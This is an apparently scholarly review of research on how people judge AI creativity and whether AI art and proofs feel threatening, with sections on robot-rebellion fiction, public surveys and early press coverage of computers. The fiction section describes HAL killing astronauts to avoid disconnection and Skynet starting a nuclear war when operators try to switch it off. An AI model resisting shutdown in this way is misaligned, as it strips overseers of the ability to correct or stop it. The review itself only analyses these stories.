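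People often regard art as the pinnacle of human achievement, so they may treat a machine that seems to make art more like a human being. Malecki, Messingschlager and Appel (2025), in *The impact of exposure to generative AI art on aesthetic appreciation*, trace this idea to the "computers are social actors" research of the 1990s. Chess provides a precedent, since the news that the computer Deep Blue had beaten the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 changed people's ideas of how intelligent computers are and what they can do.

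How people encounter a work seems to affect how they judge it. Bellaiche and colleagues describe an experiment in which people were less biased against machine-made art after watching videos of robots physically producing it. In another, listeners were more willing to accept a music-composing algorithm as a musician when researchers presented it in a more humanlike way, and they appreciated its music more as a result. A label such as "AI-created" shows people none of this, so labelling experiments may underestimate how creative a machine can seem when people watch it at work.

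### Does creativity require intention?

Some people who refuse to call AI creative may be making a point about what the word means. Pearson and colleagues review a long-running dispute among philosophers over whether a creator must consciously intend to produce something. The philosopher Berys Gaut argued that they must. If you knock over some paints in a studio and they happen to form a beautiful, original picture on a canvas, he says, you haven't been creative, because you produced it by luck. He says a tree that grows an elegant canopy isn't creative either, because it has no beliefs or desires and so isn't acting at all.

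Other philosophers argue that to call somebody creative is to praise them, and that it makes sense to praise only those who are responsible for what they do.

AI challenges the view that creativity requires intention, because its output is neither an accident nor a natural growth. An image generator responds to a request and can repeatedly produce something new and attractive. Defenders of the view call this only "pseudo-creativity". They think people who call AI creative have either forgotten to ask whether it intended anything or wrongly assumed that it did.

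Pearson and colleagues take the opposite side. They think current AI has no conscious intentions, but they propose that creativity is an ability. On their account, something is creative if its internal organisation would let it produce new, valuable and surprising things in other circumstances too. The clumsy visitor who spilt the paint isn't creative in this sense, because the visitor could knock over paints many more times without making a second good picture. Intentions still matter as good evidence that a person has the ability, but other evidence is possible.

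They argue, in part, that a theory of creativity should fit how people use the word, and that experts and journalists increasingly apply it to AI. Loakman and Lin's results weaken this part of the argument, since most members of the public they surveyed firmly declined to call AI creative. The proposal could still be right, but it doesn't describe what everyone already means by "creative."

Some psychologists want to change the definition of creativity in a way that would exclude AI. *Made in the Image of the Creator?* (2026) describes a proposal to add authenticity, which involves a connection between the work and its maker's life, values and feelings, to the standard requirements of originality and effectiveness. The paper accepts that AI can match people on the two older requirements, which makes the timing look convenient. But the proposal may only state what people had always taken for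 granted, since nobody needed to spell out a third requirement while every candidate was human.

The dispute also affects what survey answers can show about fear. Respondents who agree that AI is creative may believe creativity requires intention, and so be crediting AI with goals, which is a step towards autonomy. But they may see creativity only as an ability, which implies nothing about goals.

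### Does AI's creative work feel threatening?

People might find AI's work threatening without calling it creative. Most research on this threat borrows from intergroup threat theory, which psychologists developed to explain hostility between groups of people. The distinction between realistic and identity threats comes from this theory, where identity threats are called symbolic threats. Researchers who apply the theory to AI treat humanity as one group and machines as the other.

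A team at the University of Milano-Bicocca has produced the main evidence that AI's output feels threatening. In February 2023, about three months after ChatGPT's release, *Does ChatGPT Pose a Threat to Human Identity?* (Gabbiadini, Ognibene and colleagues, 2023) reported that people who saw ChatGPT's language abilities felt more negative emotions than a control group. Those with stronger negative emotions tended to see the chatbot as more of a threat, both to practical things such as jobs and safety and to human uniqueness. *The emotional impact of generative AI* (Gabbiadini, Ognibene and colleagues, 2025) reported three later studies with music and artworks, involving 410 participants in total. Again, people who saw AI's abilities felt worse, and those who felt worse tended to see AI technology as a whole as threatening.

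Malecki and colleagues summarise the music and art studies as showing that work attributed to AI increases identity threat. The emotional effect comes from an experiment, so it is reasonable to say that AI's output caused it. But the link between emotion and threat is a correlation, and people who already considered AI a threat may have felt more unpleasant emotions in response to its work.

In the team's most recent experiment, reported in *When the Source Is Artificial*, Gabbiadini, Manfredi and colleagues (2026) showed 138 people, nearly all of them Italian, a nine-second video of a basketball going into a hoop. Some participants saw a flawless clip and were told either that a professional had filmed it or that OpenAI's video generator Sora had made it. Others saw a faulty clip, either an AI one in which the ball passed through the rim in a physically impossible way or a human one that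 was shaky and pixelated.

Participants who believed that AI had made the clip reported more negative emotions (2.65 versus 1.88 on a seven-point scale) and more identity threat (4.20 versus 3.53, a Cohen's d of almost 0.5). Realistic threat and intention to use AI did not differ reliably. Whether the clip was flawless or faulty made no clear difference to any of these measures.

People seem to have been reacting to the knowledge that AI was involved rather than to any creativity in the clips. A ball dropping into a hoop shows little creativity, and an obviously botched version produced about the same discomfort. Gabbiadini and colleagues suggest that the clips may have reminded participants of deepfakes, which are fabricated recordings of real people. If so, their discomfort would be a worry about people misusing AI.

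Malecki and colleagues found no such effect in a larger experiment. They randomly assigned 470 Americans to three groups. One group saw a picture and read that AI had made it. Another read that the picture they saw was by Mika J. Baker, a fictional artist born in 1956. The third saw no picture, as a baseline. All the pictures were made with the image generator Midjourney and showed a woman in a street, a river landscape or a castle in the clouds.

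People appreciated the pictures less when they thought AI had made them (4.32 against 4.93 out of 7, d = 0.47), but the AI label did not measurably change anything that the Lovelace effect predicts it would. People who saw "AI art" attributed no more agency or experience to AI than the others did, and they were not reliably more willing to accept it as an artist. They also felt no more threatened by it.

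| Study | Participants | What they saw | Identity threat | Realistic threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gabbiadini and colleagues, three studies | 410 in total | Text, music and artworks credited to AI | Higher among people with stronger negative emotions | Higher among people with stronger negative emotions |
| Gabbiadini and colleagues, video | 138 | One nine-second clip | 4.20 with the AI label, 3.53 with the human label | No reliable difference |
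| Malecki and colleagues | 470 | One picture, or none | 3.73 with the AI label, 3.75 with the human label, 3.78 with no picture | 4.59, 4.50 and 4.55 |

Among people who thought the picture was AI art, those who liked it more tended to see AI as less of a realistic threat (a correlation of about −0.25) and to be much more willing to accept AI as an artist (0.49). Neither pattern appeared among people who thought the picture was by Mika J. Baker. If impressive AI art frightened people, the first correlation should have been positive. Enjoying a picture may reassure people, or people who are relaxed about AI may find its pictures easier to enjoy. The study questioned people only once, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

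The same data give the popular explanation a little support. People who attributed more agency to AI reported slightly more identity threat, with a correlation of 0.18 in each of the two groups that saw a picture. Their reports of realistic threat were not reliably higher.

### Why the experiments disagree

The questions asked before the threat scale may partly explain the conflict. In the video study, Gabbiadini and colleagues asked participants what emotions they felt on knowing that AI, or a professional, had made the clip, and told them not to report their feelings about the clip itself. Questions about threat and anxiety followed. Malecki and colleagues asked whether the picture was beautiful and meaningful, then about careers in art and AI as an artist, and then about threat. Asking people to focus on their feelings about AI could easily make them more alert to its dangers.

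The teams also excluded participants for different reasons. Gabbiadini and colleagues removed 37 of the 175 participants in the video study who had answered enough of the questionnaire, because those 37 could not correctly say who had made the clip. If the people who overlooked the AI label were also the least troubled by AI, removing them would have made the effect look larger. Malecki and colleagues removed only two people for failing an attention check.

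A third possibility is that the studies' results differ by chance. With 138 people, an experiment can reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more, and the video study found one of roughly that size. Small studies that do find an effect tend to overestimate it. The larger American study could reliably detect a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations, so it could have missed a smaller one. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that a true effect of just under 0.2 would be compatible with both results. The studies may therefore disagree only about whether there is a small effect or none.

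Novelty may matter too. The Milan team tested ChatGPT when it was a few months old, and later turned to video generation, which was not publicly available when they ran their first studies. Participants in the video study also had little experience with AI, rating their experience at 2 out of 5 on average. Malecki and colleagues found that previous experience with generative AI didn't change their results. That counts somewhat against this explanation, though they checked this only with Americans looking at pictures.

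Malecki and colleagues suggest that exposure to AI art changes people's views only if they think the art is good. They could test this by randomly assigning people to see better or worse pictures with the same AI label. Until someone does, the evidence for the idea is limited to correlations with appreciation of the art. For realistic threat, those correlations suggest that good art would make people less worried.

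PsyPost reports a set of studies in which people felt more confident in their own creative abilities after seeing content they believed AI had produced than after seeing identical content credited to another person. The researchers think people regard AI as a weaker competitor and feel better by comparison. This explanation is consistent with the view of the large majority, who deny that AI is creative.

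None of these experiments measured fear of losing control. Both teams adapted the same threat scale, which covers concerns such as job losses and challenges to what makes humans special. Even the positive results therefore concern discomfort with what AI can do, and don't show that seeing a machine's painting makes people fear losing control of AI.

### Move 37 and the Riemann hypothesis

Laboratory participants see one picture or a few seconds of video. Two public events gave people far more impressive achievements to react to.

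In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, played the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. Its 37th move in the second game was so unusual that some commentators first took it for a mistake. AlphaGo won the game and the match. Pearson and colleagues note that commentators described its play as creativity of the highest kind, a description usually reserved for artistic genius and scientific breakthroughs. Lee later said the move had convinced him that the program was creative.

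De Toffoli and Duede's *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* recounts how AI achieved much more in mathematics in 2026. In May, AI disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős that had stood for 80 years. In September, OpenAI released a proof that settled the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids, and people argued over how much credit human mathematicians deserved. Hundreds more solutions followed in October. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

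The mathematician Kit Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggested that the proof might be mathematics' own "Move 37 moment", when AI overtook humans in perhaps the most difficult kind of thinking they do. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, called it "as historic as it gets". McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, hoped that it would persuade doubters that AI is "highly capable" and does more than autocomplete. Forshaw (2026), in *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, described the event more modestly, as an Anthropic employee solving the problem "using an AI tool".

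In these descriptions, the writers praised the system's power but did not call it "creative". These are only a handful of articles, and others may well have used the word. But it would plausibly come to mind less readily than it did in 2016, because Go players who were surprised by move 37 could come to see why it was good, whereas no human has read all of the Riemann proof. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library confirmed within a day that it was correct. But as McBurnett reports, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

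*Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) called the proof "basically incomprehensible". De Toffoli and Duede go further and argue that a real proof must be intelligible and give people insight, which they say the AI proofs do not. Like the proposal to make authenticity part of creativity, this would raise the standard after AI had met the existing one. But mathematicians valued proofs that explain long before 2026, so the demand for insight is more than an excuse, although the theorem is proved even if that demand isn't met.

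The proofs did unsettle mathematicians. De Toffoli and Duede write that many are deeply unhappy, partly because the profession may no longer need people. McBurnett quotes Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, who said a month before the Riemann announcement that mathematics was leaving a "heroic age" of lone geniuses for an industrial one, and that "some things are being lost". In the terms of the threat research, mathematicians face a realistic threat to their jobs and an identity threat to their idea of what a mathematician is, and neither depends on Claude having a will of its own.

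## Stories of made beings that turn on their makers

Most people know a story in which a machine turns on its maker, though few have seen it happen. Adams, Rottinghaus and Wallace (2016) read *Frankenstein*, *Blade Runner*, *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* as versions of one warning, that technology will one day destroy us. The best-known stories all involve disaster, but its causes differ widely, and the made being's intelligence is often not one of them.

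### Bad instructions

In Jewish legend, a golem is a clay figure that a learned man brings to life with holy words. In the most famous story, the maker is Rabbi Judah Loew of sixteenth-century Prague, although writers attached the legend to him only much later. In a version that Yudl Rosenberg published in 1909, the rabbi's wife sends the golem to fetch water. It means no harm, but nobody has told it to stop, so it pours in bucket after bucket until the house floods. In other versions, the rabbi forgets to take the holy name out of the golem before the Sabbath, and it runs wild.

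Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" (1797) has a similar plot, with an enchanted broom that won't stop carrying water. The City AM column *Malevolent superintelligence?* uses the poem to mock the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who imagined a machine that destroys the world's resources to make paperclips. But the resemblance between the poem and Bostrom's scenario doesn't make the danger more or less likely.

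HAL 9000, the ship's computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), kills four of the five astronauts on a mission to Jupiter. The film leaves HAL's motive open, but Arthur C. Clarke, who wrote the screenplay with the director Stanley Kubrick, explained it in his novel of the same name. The mission's planners had ordered HAL to hide the purpose of the voyage from the two astronauts who were awake, and HAL, which was built to report the truth, could not cope with deceiving them. This conflict causes HAL to make mistakes, and when the astronauts decide to disconnect it, it tries to kill them to prevent that.

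Isaac Asimov wrote his robot stories because he was tired of tales in which robots destroyed their makers. He called the fear of such robots the "Frankenstein complex". *Great Expectations?* (Horstmann and Krämer, 2019) describes it as the fear that robots will compete with humans and either replace or dominate them. Asimov gave his robots three built-in laws. A robot may not injure a human being or allow one to come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two.

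Asimov's robots still go wrong, usually because the laws conflict, and these conflicts gave him much of his material. In "Runaround" (1942), a man on Mercury casually tells a robot called Speedy to fetch some selenium from a dangerous pool. Speedy is expensive, so its manufacturer has given it an unusually strong drive to protect itself. It approaches the pool until the danger outweighs the weak order, retreats until the order outweighs the danger, and ends up running in circles. In the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, Kanta Dihal, who studies stories about AI, calls the laws "a storytelling device" and finds it slightly terrifying that a US Navy report referred to them.

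### Feeling and ill-treatment

In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), Victor Frankenstein can't bear the sight of his creature and runs away the night it comes to life. The creature learns to speak and read by secretly watching a family in a cottage, and this learning doesn't make it violent. It hopes the family will befriend it, but they drive it away in terror. It tells Victor, "Misery made me a fiend", and offers to leave humanity alone if he makes it a companion. He begins the work but destroys the companion before she is finished. By the creature's account, a kinder maker would have had nothing to fear, but the creature is explaining its own murders, and readers may doubt it.

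Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot", from a Czech word for forced labour. His robots are made of artificial flesh, and a factory sells them around the world as workers who want and feel nothing. They have excellent memories from the start but give no trouble until Helena, who pities them, persuades one of the factory's scientists to make some of them more like people. The altered robots come to hate their masters and lead an uprising that leaves one human alive. Čapek also blames governments, which had armed robots and used them as soldiers, and the factory, which kept producing more because customers kept ordering them.

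### Intelligence and survival

Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872) describes a country whose people have destroyed most of their machines. A scholar had convinced them that machines were evolving as animals do, only much faster. He answered the objection that machines can't reproduce by saying that they do so with the help of people, as red clover does with the help of bumblebees. He expected people to keep feeding and improving machines for profit until people couldn't live without them, and did not predict an attack. This is close to what Bengio and colleagues call passive loss of control. Alan Turing later cited the novel when he predicted that machines would take control.

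Skynet, the military computer network in the *Terminator* films, most closely matches the popular explanation of why people fear AI. In the first film (1984), a soldier from the future says that Skynet became intelligent and decided that all people were a threat. *Terminator 2* (1991) adds that Skynet learned faster and faster, became aware of itself, and started a nuclear war when its operators panicked and tried to switch it off. The disaster depends on both Skynet's intelligence and the decision to put a computer in charge of nuclear weapons.

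Some dangerous machines in fiction never escape control. In Fritz Lang's film *Metropolis* (1927), an inventor builds a robot double of Maria, a woman who wants to correct the city's injustices. *From Mary Shelley to Netflix* notes that he intends the robot to cause chaos. The robot serves its maker's purpose, so the story is about misuse.

### The missing motive

No made being in these stories rebels because it is creative. The creative characters are mostly the makers, and when a machine is creative, its creativity plays another part in the plot.

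| Story | Main cause of the trouble | Part that creativity plays |
|---|---|---|
| The golem | Instructions followed too literally | None |
| *Frankenstein* | Abandonment and loneliness | Victor's invention begins the story |
| *Erewhon* | Machines evolve and people come to depend on them | Human inventors supply the improvements |
| *R.U.R.* | Workers gain feelings | The victorious robots can't work out how to make more robots |
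| Asimov's "Runaround" | A weak order conflicts with self-protection | None |
| *2001* | Conflicting orders, then self-defence | HAL praises an astronaut's drawings but makes none |
| *Terminator 2* | Self-defence against being switched off | Skynet devises new weapons after the war has begun |

In one well-known Asimov story, "The Bicentennial Man" (1976), a robot's creativity leads him to demand freedom. Andrew, a household robot, has a talent for carving wood. His owners let him keep part of the money from his work, and he eventually uses it to buy his freedom. He harms nobody, and spends the rest of his long life trying to get the law to recognise him as human.

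These are only a few famous works, and a wider search would surely find stories in which a robot artist kills. But a much larger survey supports the same conclusion. *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (Cave and Dihal, 2019) sorts the themes of 300 works of fiction and non-fiction into eight categories, and creativity is not one of them. If people expect a creative machine to rebel, they probably did not get that idea from the standard plots.

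### Four hopes and four fears

Cave and Dihal's categories come in pairs, each made up of a hope and the fear that goes with it:

- **Immortality and inhumanity.** AI might give people much longer lives, but they might lose their identity and become more machine than human.
- **Ease and obsolescence.** AI might free people from work, but they might find that nobody needs them.
- **Gratification and alienation.** AI might satisfy people's desires, but they might stop wanting one another's company.
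- **Dominance and uprising.** AI might give its owners power over others, but it might turn against them.

Control connects the hope and the fear in each pair. For example, a government that builds intelligent weapons hopes to keep command of them, and the fear of an uprising is the fear that it will lose command. In a lecture for the University of Cambridge's Institute of Continuing Education, Dihal argued that people can fulfil such hopes only by imagining machines with humanlike qualities, and that these qualities would also leave the machines free to refuse.

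Her argument works best for gratification, since a friend who couldn't refuse anything would not be much of a friend. It works less well for ease, since a dishwasher saves work without being humanlike. The framework also suggests that revolt is only a small part of the imagined danger, because the machines in stories of obsolescence and alienation may do exactly what people ask.

### The "Scary Robots" survey

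Cave and Dihal then worked with Kate Coughlan of the BBC to ask the British public about all eight ideas. *Scary Robots* (2019) reports their online survey of 1,078 members of a market research panel. They weighted the answers to represent the UK population. The 15% who had not heard of AI, or weren't sure, answered no further questions.

The rest read a definition of AI and then one sentence about each hope or fear, in random order and with no hint that the sentences formed pairs. They said which ideas they had come across in the media or in conversation. They rated each idea from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited) and how likely it was to come true on another ten-point scale. The table counts only answers at the three lowest and three highest points on each scale, so it omits people in the middle.

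| Idea | What AI might do | Heard of it | Concerned | Excited | Likely | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality | Transform medicine so that people could live forever | 19% | 21% | 25% | 19% | 28% |
| Inhumanity | Enhance bodies until people are more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 8% | 12% | 30% |
| Ease | Make daily life easier by doing more tasks | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% | 5% |
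| Obsolescence | Make people over-reliant and replace them in jobs and relationships | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% | 12% |
| Gratification | Become the perfect friend | 16% | 30% | 11% | 18% | 26% |
| Alienation | Please people so well that they prefer it to human company | 20% | 51% | 8% | 18% | 25% |
| Dominance | Strengthen the military with smarter weapons | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% | 7% |
| Uprising | Let computers become more powerful than people | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% | 16% |

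Obsolescence was the most familiar idea, closely followed by ease. Although the survey grew out of the study of fiction, more people worried about obsolescence and alienation than about a robot uprising, which came third. Respondents thought ease and dominance were the most likely to come true.

The 30% who thought an uprising likely may not have expected a revolt. The sentence they read was "AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us", which mentions neither rebellion nor harm. Someone who thought only that computers would outperform people could agree with it. The researchers also admit that, through an oversight, their wording of obsolescence covered relationships as well as jobs and so overlapped with alienation.

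The results partly support Cave and Dihal's pairing of hopes and fears. About as many people had heard of each hope as of its matching fear, though the gap was 14 percentage points for dominance and uprising. More people were concerned than excited about two of the supposed hopes, dominance and gratification. Cave and colleagues suggest that respondents saw the drawbacks despite the cheerful descriptions. Many British people may also never have hoped for a perfect artificial friend.

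In response to a separate question, about 62% disagreed that they could influence how AI develops. Asked why, they mentioned companies, politicians and scientists who don't listen to the public, or said that technology advances whatever anyone does. This was a different kind of powerlessness, because they felt they had no control over the people who make AI.

### Does fiction make people afraid?

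Films about AI reach a large audience. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020) cites a 2016 CBS News survey in which only 19% of respondents had seen none of several films such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. Writers often assume that these films cause the fear of AI. In *Are the robots taking over?* (2024), Hilliard, Kazim and Ledain write that the message of *I, Robot* and similar films fuelled "mass hysteria" about a robot doomsday. Their example is the nearly 34,000 people who signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. They don't show that any signatory got the idea from a film, and the signatories included leading AI researchers.

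Surveys find a connection between fiction and some fears. Horstmann and Krämer asked 433 people, mostly young and well educated, which of 25 fictional robots they remembered. The researchers sorted most of the robots into villains, such as HAL and the Terminators, and likeable robots, such as R2-D2 and Wall-E. People who remembered more villains were more inclined to agree with statements such as "Robots will try to free themselves from humans".

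The connection was weak. Knowledge of both kinds of fictional robot, together with exposure to real robots and reports about them, explained only 5% of the variation in these expectations. Knowing more fictional robot villains also made no measurable difference to general anxiety about humanlike robots, which depended much more on whether people liked technology.

Even a strong correlation would not show that watching the films came before the worry. People who already worry about machines may choose to watch films about dangerous ones, or remember the villains better. Horstmann and Krämer also took their statements about the future from common science fiction plots, so people who knew those plots may have found the statements more familiar. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, found that Americans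 who followed technology news were more likely to describe AI as social progress and also more likely to describe it as a Pandora's box. If science fiction fans read more technology news, researchers who ask only about films could mistake the effects of the news for effects of the films.

Experiments avoid some of these problems, but few have been done. In one published in 2018, the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Half the participants answered questions about science fiction films before giving their views on the weapons, and the other half answered them afterwards. Young and Carpenter also varied whether they called the weapons "killer robots". They describe the results in Good Authority.

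Neither the reminder nor the name made a significant difference overall. People who had seen very many science fiction films opposed the weapons more, and the reminder seemed to strengthen their opposition. The researchers assigned the reminder at random, so its effect on this group is better evidence of cause than a correlation would be, but it applies only to a small group of fans. Few participants mentioned science fiction when they explained their fears in their own words. In a separate article, Carpenter concluded that people fear killer robots because the weapons are frightening, whatever they are called.

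A brief reminder can't undo or reproduce a lifetime of watching films, so the experiment can't show whether years of *Terminator* references have affected everyone a little. In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues tested the effect of a film more directly. They randomly assigned 56 students to watch either *Robot and Frank*, about an ageing jewel thief who befriends his care robot, or a science fiction comedy with no robots in it. The students who saw *Robot and Frank* had a much clearer idea of what a care robot could do, by a point on a five-point scale, and they still had it two weeks later. They were not measurably more willing to use one, but with so few participants the researchers could have detected only a large difference. No comparable experiment seems to have tested whether a full-length film about a murderous machine makes people expect a revolt.

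Fiction can change political attitudes. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reports three experiments with dystopian stories that were not about AI. The stories made people more willing to justify radical and even violent political action, but did not reduce their trust in politics.

### Imagining a revolt without expecting one

Interviews suggest that fiction may have a role other than creating beliefs. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest, half before ChatGPT's release and half after. They asked the students to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI, however unlikely, and asked separately what the students expected.

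The students readily described a bad future using plots from science fiction, and one answered only, "Like the Matrix!" Fifty of the 60 mentioned science fiction without prompting, including seven of the eight who said it had not influenced them. One student admitted to being influenced by *The Terminator* without having seen it. The students found good futures harder to picture, and often described only a smarter home and a robot to do the dishes.

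Yet most of the students didn't expect the disasters they described. Only two of the 60 thought science fiction highly realistic, and six thought it entirely unrealistic. The students usually thought that films exaggerate a real problem, which might become serious in 100 or 200 years. A few had become more positive about AI because they found the films relentlessly negative. Vicsek and Pinter point out that people may dismiss a genuine concern because it sounds like a film, as the *City AM* columnist did with paperclips.

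How often people mention films therefore depends heavily on the question. In the British survey, 622 people described AI in their own words, and only 14 mentioned fiction, six of them naming the film *AI: Artificial Intelligence*. But a student who has to invent a catastrophe on the spot will naturally borrow one from fiction. *The Social Impact of AI and Robot Representations in Science Fiction*, a literature review in Hungarian, similarly concludes that fiction gives people a frame of reference for thinking about AI and that its effects depend strongly on context.

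In the first round of interviews, in 2021 and 2022, the students often assumed that AI would not produce real art for the foreseeable future, if ever. By the second round, in 2024 and 2025, that assumption had largely disappeared, and some students worried that AI was moving into the arts. By then many had used ChatGPT or an image generator, and they relied less on science fiction when they talked about AI. Using the software is more likely than any story to have caused this change. However, these were city students with no technical training, and different students took part in each round.

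### Other traditions, and Japan

If stories shape fear, people who grew up with different stories should fear different things. Japan is the usual test case. Its most famous robot, Osamu Tezuka's Astro Boy, first appeared in the early 1950s, and his early history is much like that of Frankenstein's creature. A scientist builds him to replace a dead son, rejects him because he doesn't grow, and sells him to a circus. But Astro Boy becomes a hero and protects people.

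*Different models of anthropomorphism across cultures and ontological limits in current frameworks* describes the common argument that Shinto, in which objects and natural things can share a living essence with people, makes the Japanese readier to see human qualities in robots. Some Japanese engineers treat feeling as a design goal, whereas in *R.U.R.* giving robots feelings brings about the end of humanity. *What makes AI ‘intelligent’ and ‘caring’?* describes robots built to affect or understand a person's *kokoro*, roughly the heart or mind, though a robot with its own *kokoro* remains science fiction.

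*Hopes and fears regarding care robots* compared newspaper coverage from 2001 to 2020 and found that the largest difference between Western European papers, particularly British and French ones, and East Asian papers was in the fear and concern they expressed.

The evidence that Japanese people feel differently about robots from people in other countries is inconsistent. In *A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents*, Diana, Kawahara and colleagues (2022) call the belief in a general Japanese "Robot Mania" erroneous. They list studies in which Japanese participants were more positive about robots than British or Korean participants. But in another study they list, the Japanese worried more than Americans and the Dutch about robots' effect on society, and in another they trusted robots less than Germans did.

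Their own two experiments compared 158 Dutch and 162 Japanese participants, using a questionnaire about negative attitudes to robots on which 70 is the most negative possible score. In the first experiment, the Dutch averaged 43.6 and the Japanese 38.0, a difference of borderline statistical significance. In the second, the averages were almost identical, at 36.1 and 36.3. The Dutch were more negative about robots with emotions in the first experiment and about dealing with robots in the second. The two nationalities did not differ reliably in either experiment on the questions about robots' influence on society, which come closest to the fear of a takeover.

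Participants also did a timed sorting task designed to detect attitudes that people don't report. They sorted pictures of humans and robots together with good and bad words, and faster responses to a pairing indicate that it comes more easily. Both nationalities slightly favoured humans, with no reliable difference between them.

Japan differs from the Netherlands in more than its comics. Japanese manufacturers supply 45% of the world's robots, and the government promotes their use. Some researchers say this familiarity makes people comfortable with robots, and others say it makes them aware of what robots do badly. Diana and colleagues think both could be true. But since familiarity could explain either a more positive or a more negative view of robots, it can't show that stories made the difference.

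The stories also differ less than the contrast suggests. Western cinema has friendly robots such as R2-D2 and Wall-E, and the Hungarian students named only Western works. Tezuka published the comic *Metropolis* in 1949, before he created Astro Boy. In it, an artificial child called Michi learns that it has no human parents and leads the city's robots in a revolt.

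## How news reports and company statements describe AI

Most people hear about new AI systems from journalists and the companies that sell them. Journalists have described computers as thinking machines since the 1940s. Companies have sometimes encouraged that description and sometimes tried hard to counter it.

### Giant brains

On 14 February 1946, the US Army and the University of Pennsylvania unveiled ENIAC, a 30-ton electronic calculator built to work out the paths of artillery shells. In a demonstration for reporters, it added 5,000 numbers in a second. It then took 20 seconds to calculate the path of a shell that would have taken 30 seconds to land. The next day's *Philadelphia Evening Bulletin* announced that a "30-Ton Electronic Brain" could think faster than Einstein.

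In *The Myth of the Awesome Thinking Machine* (1993), the computer scientist C. Dianne Martin argued that press accounts had shaped public attitudes to computers. *ENIAC* (Martin, 1995) followed up this argument by examining 43 newspaper articles and five journal articles from 1946 and 1947 about the ENIAC computer. Working mostly from headlines, Martin sorted the nouns, adjectives and verbs that journalists used to describe it. They repeatedly called it a brain or a robot, and described it as fast, intelligent, infallible and even conscious. The *Los Alamos Times* called it a "mathematical Frankenstein" while praising its speed and accuracy.

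Some journalists attributed more than intelligence to machines. Infostory's *The Undaunted Ambition of American Entrepreneurs and Inventors and the Incredible Hype* (2018) quotes a 1946 *New York Times* report that calculating machines behave "as if they had a will of their own".

The people who built early computers objected to how the press described the machines. The War Department cautioned that ENIAC did not replace original, creative thinking. John Mauchly, one of its inventors, told a school pupil that a calculating machine could do arithmetic but not algebra. In Britain, the physicist D. R. Hartree complained to the London *Times* about its phrase "an electronic brain". The paper printed his letter, but the British press kept using such phrases.

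Martin cites surveys from 1963 to 1991 in which a significant number of people still saw computers as "awesome thinking machines", and she concludes that the press was largely responsible. Her evidence for the press's role is thin. She had no survey from before 1946 and no comparison between people who read the coverage and people who didn't. The articles she studied came from the personal papers of two computer pioneers, so they may not be typical, and headlines leave out cautions that some reporters included further down. The surveys also used the newspapers' vocabulary. People who agreed with the statement that "electronic brain machines" are strange and frightening, for example, may simply have been accepting the phrase they were offered.

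### The quick moron

By the 1950s, businesses were buying computers, and office workers were worried about them. *The Cosa Nostra of the Data Processing Industry* (Ensmenger, 2010) quotes a *Collier's* magazine headline, "Can a Mechanical Brain Replace You?" IBM, the largest computer maker, began a long campaign to persuade the public that computers were not about to replace people or "take over the world's affairs".

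IBM helped sponsor the film *Desk Set* (1957), in which Katharine Hepburn plays a librarian who suspects that a new computer will put her and her staff out of work. The computer turns out to be unintelligent. It malfunctions when a technician asks it about the island of "Curfew" instead of Corfu, and a hairpin is enough to fix it.

The historian Pamela McCorduck gave a commercial reason for this approach. In a passage reproduced in NCCU's *Human Ambivalence Toward AI*, she wrote that IBM's sales executives feared customers would find the machines too psychologically threatening to buy. They therefore portrayed the computer as "nothing more than a quick moron" that could do only what people told it to, an idea they took from Ada Lovelace.

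An essay in *The American Scholar* points out that Lovelace's remark also has a less reassuring side, because a computer can do everything people know how to tell it to do. IBM's researchers were already exploring how much that might include, with Arthur Samuel programming a computer to improve at draughts by trial and error and Alex Bernstein programming one to play chess. Shareholders complained about IBM's spending on games. According to the National Academies' *Developments in Artificial Intelligence*, the company's interest in AI cooled, and an internal report from about 1960 opposed broad support for it.

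IBM still made some use of the brain image. In 1955 Time's *The Brain Builders* called IBM's computers "brains" throughout, while reserving creative thought for people. IBM commissioned reprints of the article, according to History of Information's *Time's Artzybasheff Anthromorphizes the IBM 702 as a Giant Brain*. A company could evidently use both images in its advertising, the brain to convey a computer's power and the moron to convey its obedience.

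The campaign addressed a fear about jobs more than a fear of revolt. Penn State's *Attack of the Giant Brains* describes what the historian Charles Yood found in IBM's archives, including cartoons about managers whose work a machine had taken over. Yood thinks the brain metaphor both helped people understand computers and made them anxious. He cites a 1961 government study of 20 companies in which only nine of 2,800 affected employees lost their jobs. Some of the companies avoided layoffs by moving staff or waiting for women to leave when they married or became pregnant.

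Some writers argued that machine intelligence would lead to a loss of human authority. Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man*, reasoned that if computers ever surpassed human brainpower, their judgements would be superior too, and people would be outwitted.

### Thirty years of the New York Times

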